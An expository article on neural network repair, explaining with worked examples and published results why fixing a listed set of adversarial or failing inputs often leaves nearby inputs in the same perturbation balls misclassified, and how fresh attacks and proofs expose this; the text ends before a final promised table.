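# Overfitting in neural network repair: why fixing failing examples can leave nearby adversarial inputs unfixed

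## What it means to repair a neural network

Neural network repair means changing a trained neural network to correct errors found after training. These errors may appear when someone attacks the network with altered inputs, when fog or sensor noise degrades its camera images, or when engineers check it against a written safety rule. A repair changes part of the network, often only its numerical weights, with the aim of correcting the known errors and leaving its other behavior unchanged. A common method is to train the network a little longer on the inputs it got wrong. The repaired network can then handle all of those inputs correctly but still fail on others that differ from them too slightly for a person to notice.

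### Classifiers and their nearby inputs

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each sum, and sends the results through a simple nonlinear function. In most of the networks that matter here, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with two hidden layers computes

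N(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the matrices W and the constants b are the trainable parameters. N(x) is a list of scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score, class(N, x) for short, is the network's answer. Since a ReLU has two straight pieces, a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear too: the space of inputs breaks up into linear regions, on each of which the network computes a single linear function.

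The parameters start out random. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones over a set of training examples, and gradient descent reduces this loss in repeated steps. Each step computes how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it. Because the loss includes only the training examples, the network's behavior around and between them is a by-product of training, though it is usually good.

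Adversarial examples are the best-known exception. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the network gets it wrong. The permitted alterations normally form a perturbation ball. For an input x and a radius r,

B(x, r) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every coordinate i }

so each pixel may move by at most r, up or down, independently of the others. (Geometrically the "ball" is a box.) A network is locally robust at x with radius r if

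class(N, x′) = y for every x′ in B(x, r)

where y is the correct class of x. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, and Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, require only that the class be the same as at x, which amounts to the same thing whenever the network gets x itself right.

Local robustness depends on the input and the radius. Katz and colleagues tested a small network with 300 ReLUs at five arbitrary inputs and five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network meets a requirement on every input in a region. At one input, the verifier found an adversarial example within radius 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. At three of the others, it proved that none exists even within 0.1. The slowest of these proofs took about four hours.

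### The repair problem

A requirement on a network consists of a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs for them. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines repair as taking a network N that violates the requirement and producing a network N′ such that N′(x) is acceptable for every x in the input set. The repair is pointwise if the input set is finite and region-wise if it is infinite. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2026), which compares 16 methods, defines fixing more narrowly as correcting a given finite set of mispredictions, so every repair under that definition is pointwise.

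The region-wise requirement is much harder to check than the pointwise one. For example, an attacker might alter an image x of a handwritten 7, within radius 0.1, to produce an image z that the original network classifies as a 1. The image x comes from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with 784 pixels each, where every pixel is a number between 0 and 1. The pointwise requirement is class(N′, z) = 7, which can be checked by running the repaired network once. The region-wise requirement is class(N′, x′) = 7 for every x′ in B(x, 0.1), the ball around the clean image, which includes z. That ball contains infinitely many points. Even if pixels were limited to the usual 256 gray levels, each could take at least 26 values within the ball, giving more than 10^1,100 images. That is too many to test individually, so checking the region-wise requirement takes some kind of proof.

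A pointwise repair can also be provable. A provable repair method returns a network only together with a proof that it meets the stated requirement, but that requirement may be just class(N′, z) = 7. The proof is then sound but doesn't cover the rest of the ball. The guarantee behind a "provable" repair therefore depends on which inputs the proof covers.

Region-wise repair is also harder than verifying a region, and Wurm (2026) explains why in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. Verifying a fixed network means deciding whether the requirement holds for all inputs in the region, while repairing it means deciding whether some change of weights would make the requirement hold for all of them. In repair the weights are unknowns too, and because the network multiplies them by the values passing through it, the problem contains products of unknowns. Verifying a fixed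 ReLU network needs only linear arithmetic. Wurm therefore puts the two problems in different complexity classes. These classes describe worst cases, so a particular network may be much easier to repair than the classification suggests.

### Where repair sets come from

The repair set is the finite list of failing inputs with their correct outputs. It can come from attacks, as when Chi and colleagues attacked MNIST networks to collect repair sets of between 50 and 1,000 adversarial examples. The rule these examples violate is easy to write down: the network should be locally robust in the ball around each original image.

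Natural corruption is another source of failing examples, though the rule a repair should enforce is less obvious. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a digit classifier with 96.5 percent accuracy on clean MNIST images and about 20 percent on the same kind of images under artificial fog. They set a region-wise requirement by drawing a straight line from each clean image to its fogged version and requiring the same class at every point on the line, that is, at every intermediate density of fog. For a second task, they used photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong, but they could not find a common feature among them that a repair should carry over to new images.

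With safety rules the order is reversed. Engineers write the rule first, and the failing inputs are whatever a search turns up in violation of it. (Ma and colleagues add backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has planted in a network before delivery.)

The usual test case for safety rules is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. It tells an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict". The original logic was a table of scores for these five advisories, covering 120 million discrete encounter states. Even after heavy downsampling, the table took over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics hardware, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce its scores. The benchmark has 45 such networks,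 one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLUs in six layers, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten rules on the networks and found violations of two. Rule 8 concerns a single network: if the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should answer "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. The verifier found an input on which the network did neither, confirming a fault already suspected from simulations. Under Rule 2, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and 35 of the networks violate this. Their behavior later turned out to be acceptable,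 because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory. Chi and colleagues, among others, have nevertheless used the 35 networks to test repair methods. A perfect score on this test is evidence that a method can impose a rule on a network, but not that the aircraft would fly more safely.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, still includes the same ten ACAS Xu rules and 45 networks. These networks are small enough for exact methods, but their size also makes a success on them weak evidence about image networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs.

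### Why not retrain?

The obvious alternative to repair is to add the failing inputs to the original training data and retrain from scratch. Sotoudeh and Thakur raise three objections. First, training is slow. Even SqueezeNet, an image classifier with only 727,626 parameters, took days or weeks to train on the hardware they had in mind. Second, the original data may be gone, private, or legally required to be deleted. Third, retraining can change any part of the network, so it may introduce errors that the old network did not make.

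These objections matter more in some cases than in others. For ACAS Xu, the training data is the score table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix the violation of rule 8. You and colleagues found that methods which retrain or fine-tune on selected or augmented data correct more errors than methods which target particular layers or neurons. The case for a narrower repair therefore rests more on cost, missing data and side effects than on correcting more errors.

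The cheapest narrower repair is gradient-based: take the trained network and continue gradient descent, with a loss computed at the repair set alone. It needs no original data. To judge this and other methods, Sotoudeh and Thakur set out four demands:

- **Efficacy.** The repaired network should classify the inputs in the repair set correctly. The measure is the share of the set that it gets right.
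- **Generalization.** It should also correct inputs that are similar to those in the repair set but not in it.
- **Locality.** On dissimilar inputs it should behave as the old network did. The measure is drawdown, the accuracy lost on inputs that the repair was not meant to change.
- **Efficiency.** The repair should not take too long to compute.

Fixing more of the failing examples can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. SqueezeNet, restricted to nine object classes, had 93.6 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs and 18.6 percent on a set of 752 difficult ones. When Sotoudeh and Thakur ran gradient descent on all 752 until the network classified every one correctly, accuracy on the ordinary photographs fell by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings. A more cautious variant changed a single layer, penalized large changes and stopped as soon as accuracy on a held-out quarter of the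 repair set began to drop. It caused no drawdown, but its efficacy was about 19 percent, almost unchanged from the accuracy before repair.

### Overfitting to the repair set

A machine learning model overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new examples from the same source. A repair overfits when the repaired network satisfies the finite repair set but violates the rule that the set was meant to represent. For adversarial examples, that rule is local robustness, so an overfitted repair leaves the network misclassifying other inputs in the same perturbation balls.

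An experiment by Chi and colleagues shows that this failure can be complete. They used PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's implementation of provable repair, to repair a small convolutional network on 500 adversarial MNIST images, each from a ball of radius 0.05. The repaired network classified all 500 correctly and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on ordinary test images. It also correctly classified 89 percent of a separate set of adversarial examples from the same balls. But a new search for adversarial examples, run against the repaired network, succeeded in all 500 balls. Chi and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, but their result is consistent with PRDNN's guarantee, which in this use covered only the 500 listed images. Gradient-based repair lacks even that guarantee, and its loss also doesn't measure errors elsewhere in the balls.

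A repair can fail on unrelated inputs without failing on similar ones, and vice versa. In their ACAS Xu experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur used gradient descent to repair the network that breaks rule 8. The repaired network was right on all but 216 of 5,466 further violations, so the correction carried over well to similar inputs. However, it was wrong on 650 of another 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly. Errors also rose from 3 to 181 on the sampled repair set itself. You et al. measure this kind of damage as backward compatibility. None of the 16 methods they evaluated achieved the best fixing performance while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and backward compatibility.

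Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to show the damage. In the experiment with 500 digits, Chi and colleagues also attacked the PRDNN-repaired network around 10,000 test images not used in the repair, and the network withstood the attack for only 4.3 percent of them. After repair by another method, CARE, which corrected none of the images in the repair set, the network withstood the attack for 70.6 percent. The PRDNN repair therefore probably made the network more fragile in places far from the repair set, even though its answers on the unaltered test images hardly changed.

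## How gradient-based repair fixes an input and leaves its neighbours broken

Gradient-based repair uses the same procedure that trained the network, but on far fewer examples. The user chooses the repair set, which weights to train, the loss, the step size and the stopping rule. Each choice affects how far the correction extends beyond the inputs in the repair set.

Besides the failing inputs, users often add some that the network already classifies correctly, so that breaking them raises the loss. The user can train all the weights, those of one layer, or a small selection. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which converts the network's scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If θ stands for the trained weights and L(θ) for the average loss over the repair set, each step replaces θ by

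θ − η · ∇L(θ)

where η is the step size. (In practice each step averages over a small batch from the repair set.) Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the steps could go on indefinitely and the user has to end them. The simplest rule is to stop once the network classifies every listed input correctly. A more cautious rule sets part of the repair set aside and stops when accuracy on that part begins to fall.

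People mostly find these settings by trial and error. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose a step size of 0.0001 for SqueezeNet after a small manual search. They point out that gradient descent cannot show that no better repair exists. If one combination of settings fails, the user has to try others without knowing whether any will work.

### A repair in one dimension

A network with a single input is enough to show how the repair can miss nearby inputs. Let

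f(x) = c + a₁·ReLU(x − 0.25) + a₂·ReLU(−x − 0.25)

with a₁ = a₂ = −2 and c = 1, and let a score above 0 be the correct answer everywhere in the perturbation ball [−1, 1]. The first ReLU is active only to the right of 0.25 and the second only to the left of −0.25. So f stays at 1 in the middle and slopes down on both sides, crossing zero at 0.75 and −0.75. The network is wrong wherever |x| exceeds 0.75, which is a quarter of the ball.

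Suppose an attack finds x = 1, where f is −0.5, and the repair set contains only that input. The gradient of f(1) in (a₁, a₂, c) is (0.75, 0, 1), because at x = 1 the first ReLU outputs 0.75 and the second outputs 0. With −f(1) as the loss, a step of size η adds η times this vector to the parameters. (Cross-entropy would change the length of the step but not its direction.) The scores at the two ends of the ball become

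f(1) = −0.5 + 1.5625η

f(−1) = −0.5 + η

The listed input is therefore correct once η exceeds 0.32, but the input at the opposite end of the ball is correct only once η exceeds 0.5. The table shows one step with η below 0.5, one with η above 0.5, and a repair that trains only a₁. The last column shows x = 1.1, an input just outside the ball whose correct score we assume is below 0.

| Repair at x = 1 | a₁ | a₂ | c | f(1) | f(−1) | f(1.1) |
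|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| All parameters, step 0.4 | −1.7 | −2 | 1.4 | 0.125 | −0.1 | −0.045 |
| All parameters, step 0.6 | −1.55 | −2 | 1.6 | 0.4375 | 0.1 | 0.2825 |
| a₁ only, step 1 | −1.25 | −2 | 1 | 0.0625 | −0.5 | −0.0625 |

After a step of 0.4, efficacy is 100 percent because the only listed input is correct. The network is also correct on the right half of the ball, but it still fails between −1 and −0.95. Training a₁ alone leaves the left side unchanged at any step size, so every input below −0.75 is still wrong.

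A step of 0.6 repairs the whole ball by raising c, which raises f by 0.6 at every input, regardless of the correct answer there. Inputs that were correctly scored just below 0 now score above it. One of them is x = 1.1. Its score turns positive once η passes about 0.43, but the left end of the ball isn't fixed until η reaches 0.5, so no single step gets all three inputs right. Some steps would have worked if the nearest input of the other class had been further away. A larger step can look like better generalization when it has just shifted the network toward one class, and only a test on inputs of the other class would reveal this.

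### Why the correction stops short

The loss is computed only on the inputs in the repair set. In the example, this set requires c + 0.75a₁ to be positive. But because f is made of straight pieces, it is positive throughout the ball [−1, 1] exactly when c, c + 0.75a₁ and c + 0.75a₂ are all positive. Gradient descent at x = 1 targets the second of these conditions, so it can satisfy the third, which is the one on the left, only by accident.

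One condition on three parameters also leaves many solutions. Some are good, such as a₁ = a₂ = −1.3 and c = 1, which makes f positive on the whole ball and negative at both 1.1 and −1.1. Others fix x = 1 but make the left side worse. The loss at x = 1 does not favour either kind. The parameters of a large network are even less constrained. In the repair of SqueezeNet, the correct class must score higher than the other eight for each image, so 752 images impose 6,016 conditions on 727,626 parameters.

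Gradient descent changes only the parameters that affect the loss at the listed inputs, and in a ReLU network many may not. At x = 1 the second ReLU outputs 0, so a small change in a₂ has no effect on f(1), the gradient in a₂ is exactly zero, and a₂ stays at −2 however long training lasts. The same happens in deeper networks to any ReLU that is inactive at every listed input. Its outgoing weights multiply a zero, and small changes in its incoming weights leave its output at zero. A different input in the same ball may well activate that ReLU, and the ReLU's old weights then produce the old error. A larger and more varied repair set leaves fewer ReLUs inactive at every listed input, which may partly explain why fine-tuning in Sotoudeh and Thakur's digit experiment generalized better from large repair sets than from small ones.

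The stopping rule can end training too early even on the side where the gradient is active. Suppose the attack had found x = 0.8 instead of x = 1. The original score there is only −0.1, and a step of 0.1 raises it to about 0.03. Training then stops because every listed input is correct. But f(1) is still about −0.36, and the failures on the right now begin at 0.816 instead of 0.75. An attack that stops at the first misclassified input it finds tends to produce repair sets like this one, whose inputs are barely misclassified. Training for longer pushes the boundary further out, but causes the problem already seen at x = 1.1.

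Finally, the worst input in the ball depends on the weights. Before the repair, f is lowest at both ends of [−1, 1]. After the step of 0.4, it is lowest only at x = −1, so a new attack finds a failure that is not in the repair set. In a real network the worst input can move less predictably, because changing the weights in front of a ReLU also changes which inputs activate it. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with another one-input network, in which raising a single weight from 1 to 2 moves the edge of a linear region from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Adversarial examples found before a repair may therefore be a poor guide to the worst inputs for the new weights. This would explain why the digit network that Chi and colleagues repaired with PRDNN did well on held-out adversarial examples but not under a fresh attack, although PRDNN solves for its weight change instead of using gradient descent. Adversarial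 training addresses this problem by repeating the attack as the weights change.

### Efficacy against drawdown on ImageNet

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared three ways of repairing SqueezeNet, using 100, 200, 400 and then all 752 of the difficult photographs as the repair set. The two gradient-based methods are full fine-tuning and the single-layer variant, which stops early according to its accuracy on a held-back quarter of the images. The third is their own solved repair, which computes the smallest change to one layer that corrects every image in the set. Where the table gives two figures, they are for batches of 2 and 16 images. Drawdown is in percentage points, and a negative value means accuracy rose.

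| Images in repair set | Full fine-tuning: drawdown | Single layer, early stop: efficacy | Single layer, early stop: drawdown | Solved repair, best layer: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.2 / 8.2 | 24% / 28% | −0.7 / 0.0 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 9.6 / 9.6 | 21.5% / 20% | −0.4 / −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 13.8 / 11.1 | 21.25% / 21% | −0.4 / −0.4 | 5.1 |
| 752 | 15.4 / 13.4 | 19.4% / 18.2% | −0.4 / −0.4 | 5.3 |

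Full fine-tuning and the solved repair both reached 100 percent efficacy, but fine-tuning lost more accuracy in every row. The cautious variant lost no accuracy but improved very little on the 18.6 percent efficacy measured before the repair. At these settings, neither form of gradient descent produced a network that both handled the listed images and kept its accuracy on ordinary ones.

The solved repair looks slightly better in the table than it would in use, because the layer was chosen using the test data. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of ten layers separately and reported the one with the lowest drawdown, measured on the same 500 or so photographs that supply the drawdown figures. With so few photographs, the cautious variant's gains of 0.4 points amount to two photographs. Repairing the best layer on all 752 images took eight and a half minutes, against 82 or 153 minutes for full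 fine-tuning, but finding that layer meant repairing all the layers one after another, which took over four hours. For 752 images, two of the ten layers had no solution, and the solver ran out of time on another.

This task had no generalization set because the photographs share no feature that a repair should carry over to new images. The table therefore compares only efficacy and drawdown, and does not directly show whether any of the repaired networks would correctly classify slightly altered copies of the 752 photographs.

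Training stopped early because accuracy on the held-back quarter of the repair set began to fall while the network still misclassified most of the set. This hints that learning some difficult photographs did not help with others. However, the held-back quarter of the smallest repair set was only 25 images, so a single image changes accuracy by four points and could have triggered the stop by chance.

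### Choosing which weights to change

If training every weight damages other behavior, one response is to change only the weights that seem responsible for the error. Finding those weights is called fault localization, a term from software engineering, where it means finding the faulty line in a program. It also makes some repair methods practical. According to *NeuRecover* (2022), a network has tens of thousands of weights or more, and searching for new values for all of them at once would take a great deal of computation.

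*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), an early method of this kind, considers only the weights that feed the output layer. It gives each weight two scores at the failing inputs: the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, and the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the value that passes through it. It takes the weights with the largest gradients and, from these, keeps every weight unless another scores higher on both.

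It then changes the selected weights by particle swarm optimization, a search that uses no gradients. A population of candidate settings moves through the space of possible weights, and each candidate drifts toward the best setting it has found so far and the best that the whole population has found. The measure of "best" is

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (Loss(I_neg) + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (Loss(I_pos) + 1)

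where I_neg contains the failing inputs and I_pos a sample of inputs that the network already gets right. N_patched counts the failing inputs now corrected, and N_intact the others that are still correct. (Sohn and colleagues describe a particle swarm in this first version, while later comparisons describe Arachne as using differential evolution, another population-based search.) On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Arachne reduced the most frequent type of misclassification by 27.5 percent. Sohn and colleagues present it as a stopgap until someone can retrain the network properly.

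Other methods differ from Arachne in how they choose what to change, how they change it, or both:

| Method | What guides the choice | How it changes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne | Gradient and forward impact at the failing inputs | Population-based search |
| CARE | Estimated causal effect of each neuron on the failure | Particle swarm search |
| I-REPAIR | Gradients at failing inputs compared with those at correct inputs | Gradient descent |
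| VeRe | Estimated benefit of repairing each neuron, using bounds from a verifier | Optimization guided by those bounds |

*Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022), which introduced CARE, objects to methods that repair a single layer, because the fault may be spread across several. I-REPAIR is the closest to ordinary fine-tuning, since it runs gradient descent on the weights it selects. Arachne uses gradients to choose weights but not to change them. The method in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) takes a counterexample to a stated rule, picks the neuron with the largest gradient of the violation there, and tunes that neuron's weights.

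In the one-input example, localization can make the repair of the ball worse. At x = 1, a₁ has a gradient of 0.75 and a forward impact of −1.5, while both scores are zero for a₂, so Arachne's rule would select a₁ and leave out a₂. A rule like I-REPAIR's, which selects parameters that influence failing inputs more than correct ones, would also exclude c, because c affects every input equally. The repair can then change only a₁, which gives the result in the last row of the first table. This repair keeps x = 1.1 correct, so it does well on locality, but it corrects nothing on the left because localization excluded both parameters that could have done so. Replacing gradient descent with search makes no difference here, since the search can change only a₁. Searching over all three parameters would not solve the problem either, because f(1) is the same for every value of a₂, and a fitness measured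 at x = 1 therefore can't guide the choice of a₂.

### Whether a narrower change generalizes better

You et al. provide the broadest comparison. They let the methods use half of a dataset's original test images for repair, then measured the repair rate on the other half, which is the share of the original network's errors on those images that the repaired network corrects. This tests generalization to new, ordinary images, not to altered copies of the repaired ones. Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model had an average repair rate of 14.8 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for methods that change selected neurons and 6.0 percent for methods that work on particular layers.

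On these figures narrowing the change hurts generalization, but the groups differ in more than the number of weights they change. Several of the whole-model methods also generate or select extra training data, so part of their advantage may come from the data. The methods that target neurons make for a closer comparison. You and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10 for a network that began with 86.2 percent accuracy:

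| Method | Original errors corrected | Test images newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| I-REPAIR | 19.6% | 7.36% |
| Arachne | 5.4% | 0.75% |
| VeRe | 0.5% | 0.06% |

The two columns are percentages of different totals, since the network misclassified only about 14 percent of the test images before repair. Of all test images, I-REPAIR corrected about 2.7 percent and broke 7.4 percent, so it made the network worse overall. Arachne corrected about 0.75 percent and broke about the same share. VeRe corrected very slightly more than it broke, mostly because it changed so little. More aggressive methods corrected more unseen errors but also caused more new ones, the same trade-off that the step size produced in the one-input example.

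You and colleagues also attacked the networks with small perturbations. After repair with Arachne, the attack succeeded more often on all five datasets, by 1 to 5 percent in relative terms. They suggest that Arachne overfits to the failing inputs that guide its search, but they did not test this. It cannot be the full explanation, because failing inputs also guide I-REPAIR, which lowered the attack's success rate on three of the datasets, by 22 percent on CIFAR-10. Part of that improvement may be an artifact of the measure, which counts images that the network gets right before the attack and wrong after it. A network with lower ordinary accuracy has fewer images that could be counted. This could explain at most about a third of the drop on CIFAR-10.

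An industrial trial suggests that repair works best when it changes a moderate number of weights. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, repaired a Fujitsu classifier of car images with a simplified version of NeuRecover, which selects weights that matter for failing inputs but not for correct ones. In one series they changed 16, 32, 53 or 76 weights, and 32 gave the fewest new errors. New errors increased when they scored each candidate on 1,000 correctly classified images instead of 500, although the larger set would be expected to protect the network's existing behavior. This was probably because each new error then counted for half as much in the fitness score. When they allowed no new errors in either the training or the test data, the number of repaired images fell to one or none.

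Chi and colleagues doubt that adjusting neurons based on a few samples can work well for adversarial examples, which they consider a more complex threat than backdoors. An adversarial example mixes many features in intricate ways, so they think a correction learned from a small set is unlikely to generalize. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, are more optimistic about locating neurons by their causal effect. They argue that conventional repairs often fail to generalize because they rely on statistical correlations, but their paper is a short overview without experiments.

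Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable results for narrow repair in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*. Their method, SHARPEN, ranks neurons by Shapley values, which divide credit for an outcome among contributors, and then searches for new weights without gradients. They made adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 classifier and a traffic-sign classifier by shifting all pixels once along the sign of the gradient. They used some of these examples for repair and the rest for testing. Each cell below gives the percentage change in the attack's success rate, followed by the percentage change in ordinary accuracy.

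| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| I-REPAIR | −99.9 / −14.4 | −86.2 / −7.9 |
| CARE | −90.1 / −2.1 | −96.2 / −2.0 |
| SHARPEN | −95.0 / −0.7 | −99.8 / −0.4 |

The choice of neurons mattered. When Sun and colleagues ran the same search on randomly chosen neurons of the CIFAR-10 network, the attack's success rate fell by only 0.5 percent instead of 95 percent. The number of neurons also mattered, and 20 gave the best balance, but they tested this on a backdoor. If Chi and colleagues are right about how backdoors differ from adversarial examples, the best number for adversarial examples could be larger.

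CARE succeeds here but failed on Chi and colleagues' digits, though the networks, attacks and definitions of success differ. Sun and colleagues define an attack's success rate as the share of adversarial examples that the network assigns to the attacker's target class, which was "airplane" for CIFAR-10, so an altered photograph of a cat counts as repaired even if the repaired network classifies it as a dog. The test examples were also made against the original network, so the figures do not show how often a new attack on the repaired network would succeed.

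## How to test whether a repair reaches nearby inputs

An engineer can test a repaired network in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Run it on the repair set.
2. Run it on held-out adversarial examples, which someone made against the original network and kept out of the repair.
3. Attack the repaired network itself, in the balls that the repair was meant to fix.
4. Attack it in balls around unrelated inputs as well.
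5. Prove that it is correct throughout a stated region, or run it on every input there.

Held-out examples and a fresh attack can give different results, as the one-input network from the previous section shows. After the step of 0.4, the network gets the listed input right and fails only between −1 and −0.95, a tenth of the range where it failed before. It would therefore get 90 percent of held-out examples right if they were spread evenly over the old range. But a fresh attack needs to find only one failure, and it easily finds x = −1 because the network's score falls steadily toward that end.

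For this network, a proof needs only three scores, one in the middle of the ball and one at each end. After the step of 0.6 they are 1.6, 0.4375 and 0.1, all positive, which proves that the network classifies every input in the ball correctly. But the same step made the network misclassify x = 1.1, just outside the ball, so inputs outside the ball need a separate check even after a proof.

### Five measures

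Chi and colleagues use five measures, which cover the first four tests and the loss of ordinary accuracy. Each adversarial example in their repair set comes from a ball of radius r around a clean image.

| Measure | Inputs | Result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Repair success rate | The listed adversarial examples | Share now correct (efficacy) |
| Repair generalization rate | Ten other adversarial examples from each ball | Share now correct |
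| Drawdown | 10,000 ordinary test images | Percentage points of accuracy lost |
| Defence success rate | The balls around the clean images behind the repair set | Share in which a fresh attack fails |
| Defence generalization success rate | Balls of the same radius around the 10,000 test images | Share in which a fresh attack fails |

The two repair rates count single inputs, while the two defence rates count whole balls. A ball counts as defended only if the network classifies every input in it correctly, so a network can correct most held-out examples and still have a defence success rate of zero.

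Some evaluations, such as the one of SHARPEN by Sun and colleagues, stop at held-out examples and so measure neither defence rate.

### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack is a search over inputs with the weights held fixed. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at the clean input or a random point near it and repeats the step

x′ ← P(x′ + η · ∇L(x′))

Here L is the loss for the correct class, the gradient is taken with respect to the input, and P moves any pixel that has left the ball back to the edge. Attackers normally use only the sign of the gradient for perturbation balls. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes just one such step.

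If the search finds a misclassified input, the ball is not robust. If it finds none, it may have missed one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two common reasons PGD misses adversarial examples. One is its fixed step size, and the other is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain of the correct class. The computer may then round the gradient to zero, which stops the search. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers. On one published CIFAR-10 network, PGD was ineffective until Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant.

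They therefore combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far. Its loss is cross-entropy.
- The same search with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the network's answer.
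- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

The scale-free loss is, in its basic form,

−(s_y − s_other) / (s₁ − s₃)

where s_y is the score of the correct class, s_other is the best score among the other classes, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves this ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong class at a time. It counts a ball as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

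Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that their developers had presented as robust. Measured robustness was lower than the developers had reported for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Testing with only the cross-entropy attack would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one CIFAR-10 network, which withstood that attack on 89.48 percent of test images but withstood the attack with the scale-free loss on none.

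AutoAttack can miss failures too, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, not as the ultimate attack. In the one exception among the 49, the developers had already got a result 0.03 points lower with PGD and 180 restarts. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended networks, lists a "best known" accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). This suggests that other attacks sometimes find failures that AutoAttack misses.

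A proof gives a lower bound on the share of inputs that are robust, and an attack gives an upper bound. For one MNIST network, trained so that its robustness could be proved, a proof at radius 0.3 covers 93.32 percent of the 10,000 test images, and AutoAttack failed on 93.96 percent. The true share lies between these figures, which leaves about 64 images undecided.

The result also depends on which attack the tester uses. In *DeepProv* (2025), an unrepaired network's accuracy was 97.7 percent on unaltered inputs, 3.5 percent under PGD, 38.4 percent under Square Attack and 53.3 percent under SIT. Repairs made for one attack often gave partial protection against others, but less against more complex ones. Testing a repair with the same attack used to build the repair set may therefore overstate the improvement. Chi and colleagues partly avoid this by building their repair sets with PGD and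 testing with AutoAttack.

### Fresh attacks on repaired digit classifiers

Chi and colleagues repaired two fully connected MNIST networks and one convolutional network, using 50 to 1,000 adversarial examples and radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The table below shows results for the larger fully connected network, repaired with 100 examples from balls of radius 0.05. PRDNN and APRNN solve for a weight change that provably corrects the listed inputs, and REASSURE provably corrects the linear regions that contain them. TRADES is an adversarial training method that attacks the network repeatedly during training. Drawdown is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

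| Method | Repair success | Repair generalization | Drawdown | Defence success | Defence generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 10.0 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 35.7 |
| PRDNN | 100.0 | 63.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 39.8 |
| APRNN | 100.0 | 67.4 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| REASSURE | 100.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 78.0 | 90.0 | −0.1 | 60.0 | 54.9 |

A repair can score well on efficacy and drawdown and still leave nearby inputs unfixed. PRDNN corrected all the listed examples and nearly two-thirds of the held-out ones, and it lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it withstood the fresh attack in only one ball out of 100. TRADES left 22 of the listed examples uncorrected, yet it withstood the attack in 60 balls. Ranking the methods by efficacy would have placed TRADES below all three provable methods.

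REASSURE has the largest gap between the listed inputs and their neighbours. Chi and colleagues point out that when inputs are high-dimensional, one ball can contain very many linear regions, so correcting the region around one adversarial example leaves most of the ball unchanged.

The PRDNN repair of 500 digits described earlier is part of a series on the convolutional network. The table gives the results, in percent, for the whole series at radius 0.05. "Same balls" means the defence success rate, and "test images" means the defence generalization success rate.

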